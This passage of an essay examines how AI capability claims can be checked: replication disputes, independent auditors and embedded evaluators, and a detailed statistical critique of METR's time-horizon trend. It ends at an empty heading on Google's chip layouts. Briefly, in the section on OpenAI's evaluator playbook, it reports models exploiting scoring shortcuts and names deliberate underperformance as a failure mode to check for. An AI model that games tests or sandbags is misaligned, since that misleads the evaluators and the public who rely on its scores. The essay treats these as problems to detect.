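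Most critics do not have $100,000 either. *Frontier Lag* warns that unless research grants pay for access to models, academic work on AI capabilities may come to represent "a small oligopoly of well-funded labs" with close ties to industry. The strong form would then leave the checking to the claimant's competitors and friends. Scientists have sometimes accepted results that hardly anyone could repeat. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump too expensive and complicated for others to copy, but people believed his results, probably because so many had watched the demonstrations. A laboratory can also demonstrate a model in public, but the audience sees only the tasks the laboratory chooses to show.

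If a result is expensive to reproduce, what the researchers owe beyond open code and data should depend on how people will use the claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* sets a minimum for exploratory work and applies its full requirements to claims that will inform decisions about deployment or governance. By that standard, a million-dollar result meant for a specialist workshop could reasonably be published with only its code and data. If a government is going to rely on the result, someone with the money has to rerun it first.

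Critics often find a flaw but cannot measure its effect. Lawsen could say exactly which of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were impossible, and so which results to throw out. Witkin argues that the outside engineers METR recruited to time its tasks took too long because they lacked the relevant expertise, especially on long tasks, but he cannot say by how much. Under the strong form of the view, METR could ignore his objection until he measured the effect.

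He could still estimate how much it might matter. He imagines a task that takes a typical recruit five hours and a specialist one hour. METR's graph shows the time horizon doubling about every seven months. Going from one minute to five hours takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2, doublings, but going from one minute to one hour takes only log₂ 60, or about 5.9. If his example is typical, one-minute tasks really do take a minute, and the error grows steadily in between, each doubling would take nearly ten months. Counting from a model at the five-hour mark, the wait for one that can do a specialist's month of work would roughly double, from about three years to about six.

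Witkin might reject this correction as too tidy, since he thinks the errors compound unpredictably. Even so, a rough calculation like this provides much of what the reader in Transformer asked for, at no cost. It shows that the objection is large enough to change plans and that the claimant ought to investigate it. It also suggests that if the objection is correct, the trend is slower but still there, which is hard to reconcile with not updating at all.

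### When a replication fails

Leaving the work to critics assumes that their results can settle disputes. The sociologist Harry Collins doubted this. In what he called the experimenters' regress, a scientist needs to know the correct result to judge whether an experiment was done well, but needs a well-done experiment to know the correct result. If a critic reruns the invented laboratory's tests and gets 45%, the laboratory can say that the critic used poor prompts or set up the harness badly, and it can give the same reply to another rerun. Collins thought that in deep disputes, careers, reputations and other interests help to decide which side prevails.

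The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several answers. The philosopher Allan Franklin notes that scientists can check an instrument separately from the disputed result. A critic could first run the harness on a test whose score everyone accepts, and move on to the disputed tasks only after matching that score. Uljana Feest, also a philosopher, studied the supposed "Mozart effect", in which listening to Mozart improves spatial abilities. When others failed to find it, its discoverer replied that the effect covered only one kind of spatial ability and that they had tested a different kind. Feest argues that the failures exposed a hidden assumption, which others could then examine. A laboratory that blames the critic's harness similarly concedes that its claim holds only for the laboratory's own harness.

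Earp and Trafimow give a numerical answer using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write T for "the original result is true" and F for "a replication failed". Then

P(T | F) / P(not T | F) = [P(T) / P(not T)] × [P(F | T) / P(F | not T)]

In the example, an admirer of the original researcher initially thinks the result is fifty times as likely to be true as false. If a failed replication is half as likely when the result is true as when it is false, one failure lowers the odds from 50 to 25. After ten failures of varying quality, none of which had to be decisive on its own, the odds are 0.54, and the admirer now thinks the result is probably false.

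The regress returns in the last ratio. An admirer who thinks the critics incompetent would expect them to fail whether or not the result was true, so might set the ratio at 0.99, and ten such failures would leave the odds at about 45. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the failures are independent, but ten critics who copied the same faulty setup have in effect supplied one failure. Releasing the harness helps because a laboratory cannot easily blame the setup when the critic used the laboratory's own. This is a good reason to release it, but does not show that release is enough.

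### Openness as a weapon

People who do not want to find out whether a claim is true can also demand data. In 1996 a lawyer advised the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds to seek "explicit procedural hurdles" to slow American regulators' use of unfavourable studies, according to an opinion piece in The Hill. The Nation's *Trump’s EPA Is Promoting a Conspiracy Theory Created by Big Tobacco* reports that a lobbying firm working for the company set up a "Secret Science" group, which pressed for disclosure of the data behind regulations. The US Environmental Protection Agency later proposed to base its rules only on studies whose raw data were public. Opponents said this would exclude a great many sound studies. The editorial *Obfuscating transparency?* defended the proposal, arguing that transparent reporting is an ethical requirement of research.

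The editorial has a point, since raw data allow checks that a summary does not. But a rule that gives no weight to a study without public data also penalises honest researchers who promised their patients privacy. Similarly, a safety organisation that tests whether models help with biological weapons cannot post its prompts, and a company whose model did badly would have a strong incentive to demand that it post them. Santana, in *The value of openness in open science*, concludes that scientists should keep openness but balance it against the other values that govern science.

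Claimants can also misuse the idea. The philosopher Fabrizio Macagno notes that someone facing criticism may, instead of defending a position, demand that the critic prove the grounds for doubting it, and that it is hard to tell a reasonable request from a mischievous one. A laboratory could post a million pages of transcripts and tell every doubter to find the error. This would be a complete answer under the strong form but not under the weak form, where an objection loses weight only if the critic could have tested it with reasonable effort.

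Philip Morris International used freedom-of-information law to ask for Stirling University's data on why young people start smoking, and its motives were hardly in doubt. Richard Smith, a former editor of the BMJ, said that hiding the data would make the researchers look as if they had something to conceal, and that they should beat the company with better analysis and argument. This is sound advice for researchers with time and staff to spare, but a small team can spend months answering a request that a company's lawyers can write in an afternoon.

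## The view that paid outside evaluators should do the checking

The third view is that somebody should pay outside specialists to check companies' claims. A small team with no time to answer a company's lawyers usually has no time to check its claims either.

### Why the first two views leave too little checking

Economists would call a published check a public good. Buyers have the same reason as outside research teams to wait for someone else to pay for it. Suppose 200 companies are considering buying the invented laboratory's model, and each would avoid wasting $1,000 if it knew the result of a $50,000 outside check. Together they would save $200,000, but no single company will spend $50,000 to save $1,000.

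The laboratory could check the figure for less, but buyers would have reason to doubt a favourable answer. Critics are easier to believe, but few want to check a claim they expect to be true, because hardly anyone will read a month of work confirming the 60%. Sound figures therefore go unconfirmed, and readers can't tell them from unsound ones.

Felipe Romero, a philosopher of science, made a related argument in 2018 about fields where many published findings had failed to replicate. He set three conditions for any replication scheme: replicators should gain as much from one result as from another, they should work through findings systematically, and the scheme should be able to last. He considered leaving the work to the original researchers, to readers who rely on their findings, to students or to networks of laboratories, and concluded that a separate profession would meet the conditions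 better. Its members would have their own jobs and rewards for confirming other scientists' discoveries.

In AI, a laboratory's own staff fail the first condition and volunteer critics fail the second. Paid evaluators meet the first only if their income does not depend on what they find, which is hard to arrange when the laboratory is paying them.

### Outside tests at every launch

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, show why the same people should run a test every time. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the tasks with three tools, and Claude 4 on all 500 with two. Its scores were averages of 5 runs for Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7. OpenAI used 477 tasks, and Google averaged 10 runs for Gemini 3. Each choice may have been reasonable, but readers compared the scores as if they came from one test.

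A proposal from May 2026 would have outside evaluators run every evaluation that a company reports at a model launch. The company would hand over a near-final version of the model at least a week before release and say which tests it wanted. The evaluator would use a standard harness, add the company's own harness if asked, and publish both scores on launch day, whatever they were. The evaluator could also run one company's private test on rival models without revealing the questions, perhaps in secure environments like those that *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes.

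The proposal compares outside evaluation with car crash tests. Euro NCAP, an independent programme, has rated new cars since 1997. Manufacturers at first complained that its tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Taking part is voluntary, and manufacturers do so because good ratings sell cars. The comparison suggests that one laboratory could start the practice alone, because rivals that refused would then look suspicious. The comparison is weaker after launch, because a laboratory can change its model or harness overnight, while a car stays much the same for years after its test. It is also difficult to confirm that the tested version of a model is the one on sale.

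The other comparison is with accounting. After the Great Depression exposed misleading company accounts, the United States eventually adopted common accounting rules, and after more scandals it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee auditors. Companies had hired outside auditors for decades by then, so hiring an auditor was not enough.

Standard outside runs would make scores comparable, but they would not make a test valid.

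### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, ranks audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) concern claims about safety and security, but an auditor with the same access could also examine capability claims.

An AAL-1 audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor queries several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off, and sees some internal documents. This is enough access to test the 60% claim. The auditor could write 100 new expert tasks and report that the model passed 48, but would not learn whether the laboratory had tried ten harnesses and published the best result. On safety practice, the auditor can spot an obvious mismatch between a company's policy and its internal documents, but otherwise mostly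 relies on what the company says.

AAL-2 takes months and might cost $1 million or more. The auditor sees samples of training and testing logs, interviews staff and reruns some of the company's own evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* expects this to expose cherry-picked results, so AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor would probably find the other nine harnesses. The auditor also checks that the model under test is the one customers receive, and can confirm that the company followed its own rules before releasing it. The auditor still has to assume that the unsampled records resemble the sampled ones and that nobody is deliberately hiding anything.

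At AAL-3 the engagement lasts for years, and the auditor may examine any system or decision, including all the training data. Searching that data for the 200 expert tasks would do much to show whether the model had memorised them. This access would help even more with checking safety practice, because the auditor could discover a major training run that the company had not disclosed.

AAL-4 adds several independent teams, unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware, all meant to detect determined deception. A reader would learn almost nothing more about the 60% from these additions, but they matter when a company claims that a capability is absent. One hidden model is enough to make "none of our models can design a pathogen" false, so the auditor has to be sure they have seen every model. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that AAL-3 or AAL-4 would cost several million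 dollars a year.

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. According to the paper, the two higher levels might become possible during 2027 if investment began soon. Verifying most headline numbers requires no more than AAL-2, and rerunning a published test requires less than AAL-1.

### The arrangements of late 2026

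Anthropic gave outside evaluators the most access. In October 2026 it gave six METR staff company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes this access as "employee-like" and presents it as the alternative to publishing confidential material. The company also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

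Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions, but METR may disclose them and say whether any finding depends significantly on the missing material. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

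OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors in mid-November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks does little harm to an annual risk assessment, but it would make a check on a launch claim nearly useless, because most people who repeat the claim do so within days of the launch.

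Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made with President Trump in September 2026, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors will start before those standards exist.

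These arrangements mainly address risk, so a laboratory could take part in all of them and still publish its 60% figure without any evaluator having looked at it.

### What OpenAI asks of evaluators

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) does cover capability figures. It separates three kinds of claim that an evaluation can support: that a system can do something when testers draw out its best performance, that one system beats another under the same conditions, and that safeguards withstand attack. The distinction is useful because a claimant can test one kind of claim and let readers infer another. The invented laboratory's 60%, scored with three attempts and its favourite harness, is a claim about best performance, so the test cannot support a comparison with a rival's 50%.

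The playbook asks evaluators to report the harness, the budget and the number of attempts, and to look for five problems:

- The model exploits a flaw in the task or scoring.
- It refuses to answer.
- It has already seen the answers or can look them up.
- The task is broken.
- The model deliberately does badly.

These checks can change a headline figure substantially. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts, and removing those cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Results also depend on the token budget. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

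OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its own coding agent, because a bare setup can understate what a model can do. This is reasonable when the aim is to warn of danger, because underestimating the model is the more serious mistake. But a company gains from a high launch score, so for those scores evaluators should also publish the result from a harness the company did not choose.

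### How independent the evaluators are

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but the promise in those terms not to veto reports does not stop Anthropic from ending METR's access.

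METR has acknowledged much of this about its own work. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot exercise on the risks of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that a company could leave the exercise without the public finding out, and that the work relied on METR's relationships with the companies. However, METR sent the companies the draft to notify them, not to get their approval.

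There is some evidence that an evaluator in this position will still contradict its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said that Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The contradiction was mild, since METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody knows what would happen after a finding that prevented a launch.

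A contract could at least require the evaluator to announce when its access ends, so that a company could not end it quietly. A law could go further. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would license independent organisations to judge whether companies' safety frameworks work. Checking launch scores would again not be its main purpose.

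Payment creates a similar dependence. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote notes about outside assessment. A commenter on them recalled Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron, and said it stayed quiet about the fraud because the client was too valuable to lose. Buck replied that Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with AI companies. METR lives on donations, so no laboratory pays its salaries, but it may still need companies' goodwill because they give it access and tokens.

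Evaluators and laboratory staff also know each other well. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants. Rules can deal with part of this. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people moving between laboratories and auditors in either direction.

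Such rules do not address an outlook that evaluators share with laboratories, which may matter more for capability claims than for safety claims. An evaluator who worries about powerful AI has good reason to be strict about a laboratory's claim that its model is safe. But that evaluator already expects fast progress, and may be less strict about a claim that the model is astonishingly capable. Hiring a second evaluator with different expectations would help, as would writing down in advance which results would count against the claim.

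### Too few evaluators

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says that few organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that no technical standards exist to make their results comparable. Baack and colleagues counted 139 model releases for 2025. Auditing all of them at AAL-1 prices would cost $42 million to $83 million, which the industry could easily afford. But if each audit took five people two months, the audits would require about 116 trained people working full time for a year.

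Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that the ability to check AI is not keeping up with AI, and wants public, standardised testing tools. Taylor set up the US government's AI testing centre and now runs an AI company. Shared tools would help most with launch scores, where much of the work is rerunning the same tests. Evaluators can also choose which results to rerun. The Forum says they usually pick those that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. That is sensible, but it only partly meets Romero's second condition, and a developer that helps choose can steer the evaluator away from weak results.

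### Whether access produces evidence

Brookings argued in its title that access is not evidence, and several other writers show how evaluators can have access without producing evidence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Six people can read internal documents for a year without producing a number that another team could reproduce.

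An evaluator also needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification is premature, because companies seldom make claims about risk that are structured enough to prove or refute. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found the same weakness when they scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and the wording was often too vague to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. Capability claims are easier to check, because a score such as 60% is either right or wrong once the laboratory has named its tasks, harness and number of attempts.

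Buck distinguishes generating facts, such as running a test, from analysing facts the company has supplied, and thinks the two need different skills. He also describes evaluators who turn private evidence into public conclusions, so readers learn that things look fine but not why. He does not condemn this, since it may be the only way to use confidential material, but readers must then trust the evaluator instead of the company. There is usually little need for this with a launch score, because the evaluator can publish the score of every attempt and withhold only the questions.

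Companies may also fail to act on good evidence. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific public response from the company. Companies may have fixed some problems without saying so or without crediting the evaluator, so the true rate of neglect is probably lower. Correcting a headline number requires less cooperation from the company, because anyone can publish the corrected score, while only the company can repair a dangerous model.

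### Who pays

| Payer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer being checked | Money arrives with every launch | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Government | No commercial client, and legal powers if lawmakers grant them | Political pressure and secrecy |
| A levy on all developers | Developers pay but cannot choose the evaluator | Needs a law or a binding agreement |
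| Philanthropy | No fee from the company under test | Limited money, which follows donors' interests |
| Buyers of AI systems | Buyers want to know the truth | Those who do not pay can still use the answer |

Having the developer pay the evaluator is the easiest funding arrangement to start, but the furthest from meeting Romero's first condition. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts it at the lower assurance levels, with disclosure and standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, but rules it out at AAL-3 and above.

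Government-funded evaluators don't rely on payment from the companies they check, but they still need to be open about their work, because the public has to take the results of a secret check on trust whether a government or a company runs it. The Cato Institute (2026) criticised an American framework for testing leading models because the criteria, the companies covered and the trusted partners involved would not be made public.

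Donors have paid for much of METR's work, so it doesn't have to rely on fees. But they mostly give because they worry about dangerous AI. They have less reason to pay for checking whether an AI office assistant completes 60% of expert tasks, even though a government might cut jobs because of that figure.

Buyers have the best motive to check capability claims, and large ones already run private tests. But if one buyer pays for a test and the results spread, others can use them without paying. Credit-rating agencies sold their ratings to investors until the 1970s, when they started charging the companies they rated. Many economists think this was partly because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying. The agencies later gave high ratings to mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008. Governments and large firms could avoid this problem by acting together, for example by refusing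 to buy any model unless an outsider had run the tests behind its launch figures. The developer would probably still pay the evaluator, but it would do so to satisfy sceptical customers.

A levy comes closest to meeting all three of Romero's conditions. Every developer would pay into a pool, and a body that the developers did not control would assign the evaluators, who would earn the same whether they confirmed the 60% or found 43%. The American accounting board is funded similarly, by fees on public companies, although those companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Until a law creates such a pool, the May 2026 proposal is a workable substitute. It calls for nonprofit evaluators funded by companies, governments and donors, with no company on the board and no funder so large that losing it would force them to close.

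## Two disputes over released code: METR's time horizons and Google's chip design

Two long disputes test whether critics can check a claim from released files alone, without anyone paying an evaluator for inside access. METR published the code and most of the data behind its chart of AI progress, and many outsiders have worked through them. Google published part of the code for an AI system that lays out computer chips, after reporting that the system matched or beat human experts.

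### How METR turns test results into hours

METR gives each AI model a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records which ones it passes. Most of the tasks longer than a minute come from a METR collection called HCAST. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

Each task also needs a human time. METR hires engineers, whom it calls baseliners, times them on the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. If METR has no reliable times, an expert estimates one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks rest on such estimates.

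METR then assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as the human time rises:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β is a slope that controls how sharply success falls off. A task with *t* equal to *h* gives a chance of one half, which is why METR calls *h* the 50% horizon. A computer finds the *h* and β that best fit each model's passes and failures. Solving the same formula for an 80% chance gives

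80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a horizon of eight hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 8 × 1/4, or two hours, since 1 / (1 + 2/8) = 0.8. With a slope of 2 the 80% horizon would be four hours, and with a slope of one half it would be 30 minutes. Two models with the same horizon can therefore differ eightfold in the length of task they complete 80% of the time.

METR's chart plots each model's 50% horizon against its release date. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports a seven-month doubling time for the horizon, based on models released since 2019. Forecasters care more about this doubling time than about any single model's horizon, because it lets them project when AI might complete a month of human work. The chart's web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, links to the analysis code and raw data.

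### What outsiders did with the files

Goel (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models' horizons fell during 2025. With so few tasks, a couple of extra passes could change a model's horizon substantially. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all six tasks between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Goel added that a laboratory could learn from HCAST's public descriptions what to train on, mainly hacking contests and machine-learning exercises. He did not accuse any laboratory of doing this to improve its position on the chart, since laboratories want those skills anyway.

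Goel also suspected that METR's choice of curve produced the steady doubling almost automatically. Several readers used the public files to test this. One commenter replaced the curve with a local average that assumes no overall shape, and found wider margins of error but a similar trend. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, let success fall with task length in whatever pattern the data showed. For 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, the doubling time was 130 days, compared with 121 using METR's curve. Both figures are closer to four months than seven because they leave out the slower years before 2023.

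A METR researcher replying to Goel explained that the curve matters so little because METR's tasks are spread fairly evenly across the logarithm of their length and models' overall scores have risen at a fairly steady rate. Any sensible way of finding the halfway point therefore gives steady doubling. In response to the charge that this makes the trend automatic, another commenter argued that solving one more task always raises a model's horizon, but whether the trend continues depends on when a model solves that task.

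The files also let outsiders show that the trend's future is much less certain than its past. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refitted the data with a statistical model from educational testing and estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months. Steady doubling fitted the record no better than accelerating growth. Steady doubling predicts a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, while one kind of accelerating growth predicts it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, the two forecasts are about two and a half years apart.

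Some reanalyses of the same files differ widely. The educational-testing model gave an 80% horizon of about five minutes for the newest system it covered, compared with METR's 42. A statistician who works with METR had independently built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice METR's. The statistician guessed that the two models treated tasks without human times differently. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measured the longest task on which an AI model is more reliable than the human baseliners, instead of fixing the success rate at 50%. On that measure the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months on METR's over the same period. These results could differ without any arithmetic mistakes, because the analysts were asking different questions of the data.

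One outsider made a mistake, and METR caught it. In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a person who had written one of the tasks first reproduced METR's headline result. The contributor then kept only the HCAST tasks that had never appeared online, which moved the projected date of a one-month horizon later, to 2039. METR's staff replied in the comments that this filter had also removed every task shorter than a minute. Older models pass only those tasks, so they dropped out of the analysis, leaving about two years of data. A co-author of the paper calculated that this made the margin of error on the trend nearly seven times wider. When the contributor put the short tasks back, the projected date was 2030, only half a year later than with the full set. METR and the contributor could check each other's work because both had been open about what they did.

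Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, did the most thorough analysis. They reproduced the chart, then used the data to estimate how the difficulty of a task for AI rises with its human time, where METR had assumed a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold gain. On tasks left out of the fitting, their method predicted results better than the METR fit they compared it with. It also moved some models' horizons outside METR's published margins. They do not dispute the exponential growth.

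Contamination was harder to settle. Of the 35 families of related tasks that Witkin could check, 11 had solutions on the public internet and ten more had the problem online without its solution. He argued that models may have memorised some answers, which would inflate their horizons by an unknown amount. Outsiders can drop the suspect tasks, as the contributor did, and METR did the same in March 2026. By then 34 of the 228 tasks had both problem and solution online. Leaving them out changed most horizons by 5% to 10%, but cut Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of that drop came from losing its high scores on RE-Bench, a handful of long AI-research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. METR could not settle the question even by publishing everything it has,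 because only Anthropic holds the training data.

### The human times

Nguyen and Fithian assumed that METR had measured human times well. Almost everyone who refitted the chart made the same assumption, because the code processes the times but can't be used to check them. Witkin's main complaints are about how METR measured those times.

The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mainly through METR staff's professional network, and collected 563 attempts. The first version of the chart used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. Witkin objects that three people from one social network can't represent engineers in general, let alone all humans.

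He also objects to the pay. Baseliners earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus a bonus for success and another for being the fastest on the task. Witkin says the average baseliner gained by working slowly, since only one person could win the speed bonus, but the arithmetic is less clear. An engineer on $100 an hour who stretched a five-hour task by an hour would earn another $100 but risk losing the speed bonus, which was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, or about $500. Slowing down would pay only if the extra hour cut the chance of winning by less than 20 percentage points, and it would gain the engineer nothing if they could have spent the hour on another paid task. The scheme may have lengthened some times, but nobody can say by how much without trying a different one.

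Witkin's best evidence comes from METR, which gave some problems from its own software to both baseliners and the engineers who maintain that software. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. That gap reflects familiarity as well as skill, because even a better engineer would need time to read code they had never seen.

METR accepts much of this. Its chart page says that its human times "likely overestimate" how long an expert would need, because baseliners know far less about a task than people who do such work daily. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelance contractor. That is a fair comparison for AI models, which also start without background knowledge, but a much weaker claim than most people take from the chart. An employer who reads "eight hours" as an experienced employee's working day has misread it, possibly by a factor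 of five or more.

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, published a list of the chart's limits for METR. He wrote that the people whose times set the human baseline were skilled professionals, but that engineers at a leading laboratory would be faster. Different conventions for calculating the times could shift the horizons by more than a quarter. Horizons for work that requires looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and Kwa said he did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He still stood by the doubling time, which he considered the important result.

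### Whether the trend survives bad human times

Defenders of the doubling time usually argue that an error in the human times would affect every task alike. If every task takes people a quarter of the time METR lists, a model with a 15-minute horizon has a true horizon of just under four minutes, and a model with an eight-hour horizon has a true horizon of two hours. The ratio is still 32, or five doublings, so the doubling time doesn't change. But every milestone on the chart would arrive two doublings later, or about 14 months at the original rate.

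The defence fails if the error grows with task length. Suppose the 15-minute figures are correct but the tasks METR puts at eight hours really take two. At seven months per doubling, models take 35 months to go from a measured horizon of 15 minutes to one of eight hours. The true horizon would have risen only eightfold in that time, so each of its three doublings would have taken about 12 months.

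Kwa replies that METR's tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with length would barely change the doubling time. This is true over the whole chart, since a factor of 10,000 is about 13.3 doublings, and losing two of them raises a seven-month doubling time only to 8.2 months. Recent progress covers a much shorter range, so the same error matters more there. By Gulyas's figures, the best model of June 2024 had a horizon of about 15 minutes, and in February 2026 METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours. The error in the example would fall almost entirely within that range, raising a recent doubling time of 4.3 months to about 7.2 and largely removing the apparent speed-up since 2023.

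Kwa reported that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, had raised this worry about 2025. Most of the longer tasks have no baseliner times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated. The statistician who works with METR thought only about five of the 30 longest tasks had baseliner times. The contributor to HCAST gives a reason to distrust the estimates used in place of those times. METR's file lists the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. The estimate drew on hours that a tester reported, and both the tester and the contributor earned more if the number was higher.

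It is not obvious which way the errors run, however:

- **Long tasks may be too long in the file.** METR's March 2026 analysis found that about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In data that noisy, the tasks at the top of the list tend to be there partly because someone overestimated them. A rough adjustment for this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, with a very wide margin.
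- **Long tasks may be too short in the file.** METR averages only successful attempts, and baseliners could drop a task or run out of time at about eight hours. The people who would have taken 20 hours never enter the average.
- **Short tasks may be too long as well.** METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. If half of each 15-minute figure is overhead of this kind, the example above has four doublings in 35 months instead of three, and the doubling time is about nine months.

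ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is the best evidence so far that the trend does not depend on the details of the human data, and it is strong evidence against Witkin's claim that people can learn nothing from the chart.

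It is still unknown whether METR's stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they would have for the engineers who did the easy ones, which could change the doubling time. Testing this requires comparing the same engineers across tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data. New human times for the longest tasks, perhaps from a study that METR and its critics design together, would test much more, but collecting them would be expensive. METR spent more than $150,000 on baselining for the original paper.

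### The correction of March 2026

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected an error in its time horizon calculation. Its program was supposed to find the values of *h* and β that best fit a model's results, but it also penalized steep slopes, a form of regularization, strongly enough to flatten the curves slightly. A flatter curve fitted to a strong model's results crosses the 50% line further to the right. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. It also raised 80% horizons, because a steeper curve stays high for longer.

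METR did not say who found the error. Alex Barry's detailed note for METR credits nobody, and neither do the list of changes on the chart page or METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The episode therefore can't count as a success for either outside critics or METR's own checking. METR had linked to code for reproducing its figures since March 2025, so outsiders had almost a year to notice the penalty. Many of them were replacing the curve altogether during that time, and people who replace a method may never look closely at how it works.

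Besides the correction, Barry's note tried other reasonable curves, which for recent models lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He also altered Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better. Under the original formula, a strong model should almost never fail a one-minute task, so a few such failures force a shallow slope, and a shallower curve reaches 50% later. Removing those failures allows a steeper curve, which reaches 50% sooner.

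Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Outsiders can use the public files to find weak spots in the current tasks, but few could afford to build longer ones.

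### Google's chip layouts

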